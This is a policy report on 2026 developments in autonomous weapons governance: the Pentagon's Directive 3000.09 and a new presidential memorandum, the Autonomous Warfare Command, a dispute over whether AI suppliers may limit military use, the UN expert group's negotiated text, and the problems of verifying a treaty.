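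On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. In early December, the latest known public version was still the January 2023 edition. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so some legislators may know more.

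The memorandum partly indicates what an update should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which does not require a person to approve each attack. It does not order the Pentagon to abandon the standard of appropriate human judgment.

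Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much should change. Crowell & Moring (2026), an American law firm, thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties. NOTUS reports in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the once obscure directive became central to Washington's debate about military AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions.

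### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon aims to have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. The memo, dated 30 November, sets a 7 January deadline for nominating the commander.

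Accounts differ on how much a new combatant command depends on Congress. Vincent writes that creating one requires legislation. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate must confirm its commander and special budget powers may need a new law. Support in Congress looked tenuous in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The November memo notes that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

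The command could improve supervision by making one office responsible for problems that no single service now handles, but it could also weaken supervision because its purpose is to get more autonomous systems into use. A Senate proposal would give a similar command authority over operational testing, so the organisation promoting the weapons would also be in charge of testing them.

In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the command's planners promise that competitions, exercises and combat will determine what the Pentagon buys in quantity, and that nobody will declare a system ready "on paper". Realistic trials are better evidence than a manufacturer's claims. But if the planners measure combat performance only by targets destroyed, a drone that hits 95 tanks and five buses could rank above a more cautious one that hits 80 tanks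 and no buses. They would have to count the buses too, but a force that cannot send anyone to the wreckage may never learn what its drones hit.

### Rules in other countries

Britain uses language that sounds stricter than the American phrase. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, compares the two. JSP 936, a British defence directive of November 2024, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight". Britain's wider policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), refers to meaningful human control through human involvement that suits the context. But this involvement may consist of setting a weapon's operating limits in advance, without watching it in real time. A British officer and an American officer could therefore both launch the radar-hunting munition without planning to approve its final target.

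NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The wording closely follows the first of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. In 2019, Australia told the Geneva expert group that its approach was a system of controls, running from legal rules and design through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after an operation. In September 2025, 42 states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement to the group. Australia was not among them, and The Cove describes its position there as permissive in form.

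Much less is known about the internal rules of China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine.

- China has told the Geneva group which weapons it would consider unacceptable, including ones that nobody can stop once they have started. This does not reveal who in the Chinese military must test or approve a weapon.
- Russia's defence ministry adopted a policy document on weapons with AI in 2022, but any human control over the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently had to come before launch.
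- Israel's military cites its own directives on examining targets, but outsiders cannot check how officers apply them.
- The Ukrainian defence ministry's assurance that a human decides to use AI guidance could mean approving each target or only launching the drone.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States has tried to spread its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it announced in The Hague in February 2023. The American government regards the declaration as an extension of Directive 3000.09. Supporting states say they will conduct legal reviews of weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycles and make it possible to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has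 no inspectors.

It also says less about the danger of accidental war than it once did. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed later in 2023 left this out.

The State Department's list of countries supporting the declaration had 58 entries when it was last updated, on 27 November 2024. It includes Britain but not China or Russia. The department still had the list online in August 2026, which suggests that the United States has not formally withdrawn. But the list predates President Trump's return to office, so it is weak evidence of how many governments still actively support the declaration. Supporting countries do not have to report whether they have changed their own rules.

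### Whether a supplier may set limits

In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic over who may decide how closely humans supervise a weapon. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon then took what the journal calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

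The June memorandum made the government's view a general policy. No company may have the ability to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can make exceptions for up to a year, but the agency's head must report them to two of the president's advisers. Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

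The government has a strong argument for keeping control of software during operations. If a company could switch off its software during a battle, soldiers might die because of a decision by unelected people whom commanders cannot question. Suppliers would also disagree about what to forbid. One might forbid all autonomous weapons and another only those that target people, so a force using both companies' software would have two sets of rules, with no public debate about either. A supplier allowed to tighten supervision could also loosen it, for instance to win a larger contract.

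Refusing to sell a product for a particular use is different from keeping a switch that can disable it. A company that believes its software will confuse buses with armoured vehicles has a moral reason not to supply it for that use. It may also know more about the software's faults than the officials who review the weapon. "Any lawful use" is a loose limit when the law sets no maximum error rate and does not always require a link to an operator.

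A supplier's refusal is still a weak form of supervision. The government can turn to a competitor, and the memorandum tells agencies to buy from several suppliers. A company may also be unable to see how a military uses the company's software on classified networks. Its restrictions can delay careless use and draw attention to the danger, but they will rarely prevent such use.

Legislators have a better claim to set the limits, because voters can remove them and their rules would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier. The measures Congress has enacted mostly demand information about changes to the directive, deployments and waivers. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but that approval does not make them law.

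### Speed and adversaries

Military leaders reply that slow supervision leads to deaths. Hegseth told troops in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. According to the June memorandum, competitors also deploy autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. Few people would want their own soldiers to face such systems with inferior weapons because approval was delayed.

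A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September applies this reasoning to weapons that stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

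Suppose, with invented figures, that enemy drones kill one soldier at a base every 20 days, and that a new gun would stop them all. On average, 4.5 soldiers would die during a 90-day review and 0.5 during a 10-day review. Counting all lives equally, the longer review is worthwhile only if the extra 80 days prevent more than four deaths from the gun's mistakes. The answer might differ for a weapon sent to hundreds of bases, since one overlooked fault could kill people at any of them. The force could also let the threatened base use the gun under tight limits while testing continued, and the September memo provides for temporary approvals of this kind.

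The memo also requires that any rejected request go to a central task force with a signed explanation. Unless approvals need equal justification, reviewers face the same pressure to agree as an operator whose superiors question only her refusals. Requiring signed reasons for both approvals and rejections would keep the pressure for speed without favouring either decision.

The argument from adversaries justifies developing autonomous weapons and learning to defend against them, but it is a poor reason to test them less, because a weapon that hits the wrong target also wastes ammunition, endangers friendly troops and can bring a new enemy into the war. Speed matters most to a ship's crew facing incoming missiles, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts the ship's defensive guns from senior review.

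### Enforcement from inside

Internal rules can be far more specific than a treaty, and a ministry can change them within weeks of discovering a fault. If investigators found that a type of munition misidentified buses as armoured vehicles, the Pentagon could withdraw the munition the same day, but it can also loosen a rule just as quickly.

The best recent evidence on how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance is an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the findings. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI, which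 come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. Even so, Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for weapons, and officials who do not know whether it will happen are unlikely to be planning for it.

In February 2026, the office that helps teach the department about these principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The department has hundreds of AI projects, so a rule that depends on expert advice will have little effect if only three people are employed to provide that advice.

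People harmed by a weapon gain no remedy from such rules. The June memorandum expressly creates no right enforceable in court against the United States or its officials. If an official waived a review and the weapon then struck a bus, superiors could discipline the official, but they might have asked for the waiver. Directive 3000.09 is therefore better evidence that the Pentagon accepts a demanding duty than that it fulfils that duty.

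Much of the secrecy is unnecessary. Armed forces have good reason to hide how a weapon recognises its targets, since an enemy could use that to deceive the weapon, but much less reason to hide how many weapons entered the senior review last year, how many failed and how many received a waiver.

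## Arms-control proposals for autonomous weapons

A ministry can loosen its own rules with a memo, but a state that has joined a treaty must either comply or openly withdraw. A treaty could also bind armed forces that publish no rules of their own, if their governments joined. Most proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons have two tiers, prohibiting some of the weapons and regulating the rest.

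### Two tiers

In the ICRC's version, the first tier would ban autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating international humanitarian law, including unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly. States could keep other autonomous weapons but would have to limit their targets and the area, duration, scale and situations in which they are used. Human Rights Watch (2021) would add a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which could cover weapons that no one thought to list.

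For a weapon in the first tier, a party would have to cancel any project to develop it, destroy its stocks and stop its companies from exporting it. Better testing or closer supervision would not make the weapon acceptable. For a weapon in the second tier, the party would have to write limits into its orders, test the weapon against them and make sure its commanders understood the results. A swarm that kept learning after launch would probably belong in the first tier. Phalanx and the munition that searches farmland for radar vehicles would belong in the second.

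The tiered design is popular partly because no navy would have to give up its missile defences. Switzerland and the United States both used it in September 2026 to judge the expert group's text. But governments disagree about which weapons the first tier should prohibit. No state would lose a lawful weapon if the tier covered only those that are already unlawful, but a ban on every weapon that targets people would require some states to abandon weapons that their lawyers consider legal.

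### The path to 2026

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, then passed the subject to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Article 36 (2019), a British research and campaign organisation, noted that all but one of the principles dated from 2018 and criticised France and Germany for presenting them as a political declaration. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it through 30 days of formal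 meetings. He told Reuters in March 2026, according to ThePrint, that waiting would let technology overtake the talks. The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September.

### What the group agreed

The chair gave the clearest account of the last changes when he presented a revised draft on 3 September. The United Nations transcript of his remarks is automatically generated and unofficial. Delegates kept editing until the following night, so the adopted wording may differ in places from what he described. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows the starting point for the year's negotiations.

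The group kept a broad characterisation of autonomous weapons. Another United Nations transcript records the chair saying, shortly before adoption, that it depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A drone sold for use by pilots would therefore count if it could also find and attack targets by itself. But the December draft allowed for some types of system to be excluded later, and Türkiye noted that this reservation was still in the text.

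The September draft retained three bans on use. They cover autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and attacks directed at civilians or civilian objects.

On 3 September the chair made the largest cut, removing the whole paragraph on what states may do before they use a weapon. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those afterwards. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already had.

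Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany and New Zealand regretted the deletion of the paragraph. Without it, the text rules out using an unlawful weapon but not building or selling one. Germany said it still considered these issues an integral part of future negotiations.

**Control and human judgement.** The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The September draft dropped the word "human" before "control". According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker from Nottingham University objected because these weapons put the human role in doubt. Without the word "human", "control" could also mean control by software.

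The September draft also added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on exercising judgement. Sri Lanka warned that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference during intense fighting. Existing law already requires attackers to take only feasible precautions, which could be used to defend the change. But a commander who cannot take a particular precaution must still decide whether the attack is lawful, and a vague exception for feasibility might seem to excuse her from making that decision.

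Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, feared that states would treat the detailed measures as options to choose from. In December these measures included limiting the targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and making sure people could deactivate the weapon in time. Another would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. This measure apparently remained in some form, because Türkiye put on record that the measure still allows autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised.

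**Life-cycle measures.** The December draft did not require weapons to be predictable or reliable. By July the chair had added a requirement that their targeting functions be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September he dropped "explainable", which Chile and the campaigners regretted, but kept the other three. Of these, traceability could matter most to investigators. The speaker from Nottingham proposed defining it as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

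The wording on legal reviews of new weapons also changed from "should" to "must", although Türkiye accepted this only to the extent of each state's existing obligations. The provision on reviewing modified weapons, which Peru had praised on 3 September, was removed on the final day.

**Accountability.** The principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine remained. The December draft also required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations. The chair shortened a paragraph, apparently the one containing this requirement, and explained that it should not interfere in states' internal matters.

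### Restated law, new duties and advice

| Provision | Change between December 2025 and September 2026 | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Kept | Restated law |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Kept | Restated law, in the ICRC's view |
| No making, stockpiling or transfer of unlawful weapons | Removed | Partly a new duty |
| Control and human judgement | "Human" removed before "control" | Disputed |
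| Limits on area, duration and number of attacks | Kept in some form | New supervisory duty |
| Predictable, reliable and traceable functions | Added | New supervisory duty |
| Legal review of a new weapon | "Should" became "must" | Restated law for parties to Additional Protocol I |
| Review of a modified weapon | Removed | Advice |
| Measures against automation bias | Kept | Advice |
| Investigation of possible violations | Shortened | Restated law |

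The "new" duties would become new legal obligations only if states put them into a binding protocol. France reminded delegates that they were not writing a treaty, and Türkiye recorded that the text creates no legal obligations. Most of the firm wording repeats existing obligations, and most of the measures that would change how officers supervise a weapon are recommendations. In a March statement, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for deleting a phrase that separated the life-cycle measures from states' legal obligations, so that the measures could become law.

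The chair called the result monumental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as "significantly watered down" but still useful as a basis for talks. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The result can be both monumental and watered down, since 128 states had never before agreed on so much detail, and they reached agreement partly by removing provisions that would have burdened some of them.

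### Two rules the ICRC would add

The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two further rules in August 2026. One would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The other rule would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

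The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of killing civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. It also warns that armed groups and criminals might acquire these weapons, and that police and security forces might adopt them, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the November conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

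The second rule covers objects that return to civilian use before a weapon finds them, such as the bus. The ICRC says earlier versions of the expert group's text contained this limit. The December version used the looser phrase "military objects", and by July the text no longer included the limit.

Together, the rules would prohibit a sentry gun that fires at anyone who approaches. They would allow the radar-hunting munition, even with soldiers inside the vehicle, because its target profile represents the vehicle. The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would break the second rule if, as investigators believe, software selected propane tanks there as targets. Propane tanks are not military by nature, even at a station where army lorries refuel.

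The rules would have military drawbacks. Soldiers defending an outpost surrounded by a fence and a minefield, with no civilians for miles, could not use an accurate autonomous gun against troops storming it. Soldiers also travel in pickup trucks and on motorcycles, which are civilian by nature, so an army could not send an autonomous weapon to find them. Under heavy jamming, an autonomous drone might be the only drone that could reach them.

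A supporter of a ban can reply that treaties have to work for careless armies as well as careful ones. An officer does not need to calculate an error rate to apply a ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people, and the ban gives surrendering soldiers some protection that does not depend on software recognising them. This argument for a ban is good where the weapons would be used among civilians, but weaker for the isolated outpost, where the remaining objections are about surrender and whether a machine may kill a person at all.

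### What governments and campaigners want

Stop Killer Robots wants every essential measure for human control to become a legal obligation. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any others that states cannot use while following those measures. Austria wants a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria told a preparatory meeting in September that another round of discussion would not settle the outstanding issues.

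Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussions. It told the same meeting that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. Türkiye stated that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. It wanted a framework that recorded where states agree and did not restrict legitimate research and industry.

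China's position was more open. It supported the continuous development of rules for new technologies within the CCW and wanted a mandate reached by consensus. It said it had made concessions on key points but that some of its concerns about the draft remained unanswered. These statements did not commit it to supporting or opposing a binding protocol.

The United States praised the text for identifying prohibitions and developing a regulatory framework. In September, it mainly wanted the text to describe existing law accurately, since states belong to different treaties. For example, Russia wanted to restore a statement that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". American delegates objected that some rules apply only to particular technologies, such as mines and incendiary weapons.

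Opponents of a treaty raise serious objections, but these are better reasons for narrow prohibitions and a procedure for revising them than for having no binding rules. The weapons are still changing, and a ban written around today's failures could outlaw a machine that later proved safer than soldiers. Careful states might also obey a treaty while their enemies did not. A narrow prohibition, such as one on weapons whose effects nobody can limit, would not prevent anyone from developing a safer machine.

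### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that more than 100 states wanted a treaty, that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits, and that the United States did not support binding rules. Because the conference decides by consensus, the objectors could block a mandate to negotiate.

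The parties instead gave the GGE two years to produce an instrument. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open, Anews reports. She acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots objected that the mandate sets out no clear path to binding rules.

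The new mandate goes further than the old one, which only allowed the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument. But it does not change how decisions are made, so Russia or the United States can block binding rules again in 2028 if either still opposes them. The group could then finish on time with a political declaration much like the one many states endorsed in 2023.

### How much support a treaty has

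In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. A resolution in the same committee had won 156 votes a year earlier, but Stop Killer Robots (2025) called it a "modest approach" because it did not call for urgent negotiations. The seven-vote increase therefore understates the change, since the 2026 resolution made a stronger request.

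Voting for a resolution is a weak commitment. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a smaller group of more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Only 42 had joined a statement saying so in September 2025. This group is a better guide to which states might begin a treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution, although being ready to negotiate does not oblige a government to sign the result.

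### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters can negotiate a treaty without waiting for consensus in Geneva, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after a CCW review conference in 2006 failed to agree on negotiations, and 94 states signed that treaty in December 2008.

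Supporters could also use the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. In 2013 the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a conference.

A treaty made in this way could contain both of the ICRC's rules, and no single government could remove them. But the governments that could have vetoed it would probably not join. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. A separate process would also compete with the GGE for diplomats' time during the next two years, and would give Russia a reason to say that the other side had abandoned the CCW.

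The precedents are also imperfect because many officers thought by the 1990s that anti-personnel mines had limited military value and harmed their own troops, while few think that about drones that can resist jamming. Supporters of a treaty would therefore be asking states to give up weapons that many armies are only beginning to want.

### How anyone could check

Autonomy lies mostly in software, so a ban on it is hard to verify. An inspector might examine a drone and find that a pilot must mark each target. The next day, its owner could install an update that lets the drone find targets by itself, using the same camera, computer and warhead.

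Inspecting more drones solves only part of the problem. If 1% of a large stock had a forbidden mode, an inspector who tested 300 drones at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But even testing every drone would not detect a mode that the owner added after the visit.

An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes whenever the program does. On a later visit, a matching fingerprint would show that the software was still the approved version, without the inspector having to keep a copy. Someone would still have to establish what the program did. The owner could also swap the software between visits or hide other drones.

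Governments will resist showing their code for fear of helping an enemy. Türkiye put on record in September that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes this fear as a wider obstacle. It is reasonable here, because an enemy who learned how a weapon recognises a tank could disguise its own tanks or make the weapon mistake a bus for one.

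Logs would give investigators evidence about actual strikes. A sealed recorder could store the sensor image, the software's classification, any human approval and the time of each step. It could show that an operator approved a target after half a second, which inspecting the drone would not reveal. To discourage a force from withholding records, a treaty could require it to account for every munition it launched. If observers documented 50 strikes and the force produced 45 logs, it would have to explain the other five. But the recorder would often be destroyed with the munition, and its data would be lost unless the munition had already transmitted it, which jamming could prevent.

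States could also limit features that outsiders can see or measure.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | What a program could do on the day of the visit | The owner can change it afterwards |
| Software fingerprint | Whether a program still matches the approved version | It does not reveal what the program does |
| Sealed logs | Whether a person approved a particular strike | The owner can withhold them |
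| Limits on range, flight time or warhead | Whether a type of weapon complies | They also restrict piloted weapons |
| Closed areas | Whether a weapon entered | The owner can deny that it was theirs |

The Soviet Union and the United States dealt with a similar difficulty in START I, their 1991 treaty on strategic weapons. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so inspectors did not have to count the warheads on every missile. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise count every drone of a given type as autonomous if any version could select targets. The chair's test of capability would suit this approach. But many ordinary drones carry a camera and a computer that could run target-selection software, so the rule might cover much of an army's stock, and armies would be unlikely to accept it.

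Limits on conduct are easier to check than limits on capability, so the proposed agreement on autonomous incidents relies on behaviour that other navies can see.

Some treaties are useful despite weak verification. The CCW's 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used such weapons regularly. Under the landmine treaty, parties mainly report on their own stocks and answer one another's questions. These arrangements work best when a state would gain little by cheating. A state that secretly kept blinding lasers would be unlikely to win a war with them, but one that secretly kept thousands of drones able to hunt soldiers through jamming might gain a great deal. Rivals unsure whether to trust it could hedge by keeping the same software ready to install.

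### A treaty without the main producers

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if Russia and the United States stayed out, international humanitarian law (IHL) would remain the main legal limit on how their commanders used autonomous weapons. A new prohibition could become customary law if enough states followed it because they believed the law required it, but a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming could normally claim an exemption.

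Countries and companies outside a treaty sometimes change their behaviour anyway. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making them, although the United States had not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The company cited falling orders and a political climate that made it harder to get sales approved.

The war in Ukraine has shown that such restraint can be fragile. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024, although Ukraine was a party to the landmine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving that treaty. States that feel threatened may likewise leave a treaty on autonomous weapons, particularly if their enemy never joined. According to LB.ua, Ukraine supported a new protocol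 in November 2026 or was at least prepared to accept one, but it has stronger reasons than most countries to want drones that work without a radio link.

Even a treaty among willing states would stop them from buying autonomous weapons that target people, developing them in military laboratories or letting their companies build them. These states would also have to decide how their troops could fight alongside allies that had such weapons. The cluster munitions treaty allows joint operations with states outside the treaty, but forbids a party to expressly request cluster munitions when the choice of weapon is entirely its own. A similar clause would let a Dutch officer serve in an American-led operation but stop her from ordering an autonomous attack on people.

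Parties could also refuse to supply parts for prohibited weapons. This would work better for specialised sensors than for ordinary computers, because a seller may be unable to tell whether a commercial minicomputer, like the one in the type of drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, will guide a farm robot or a weapon.
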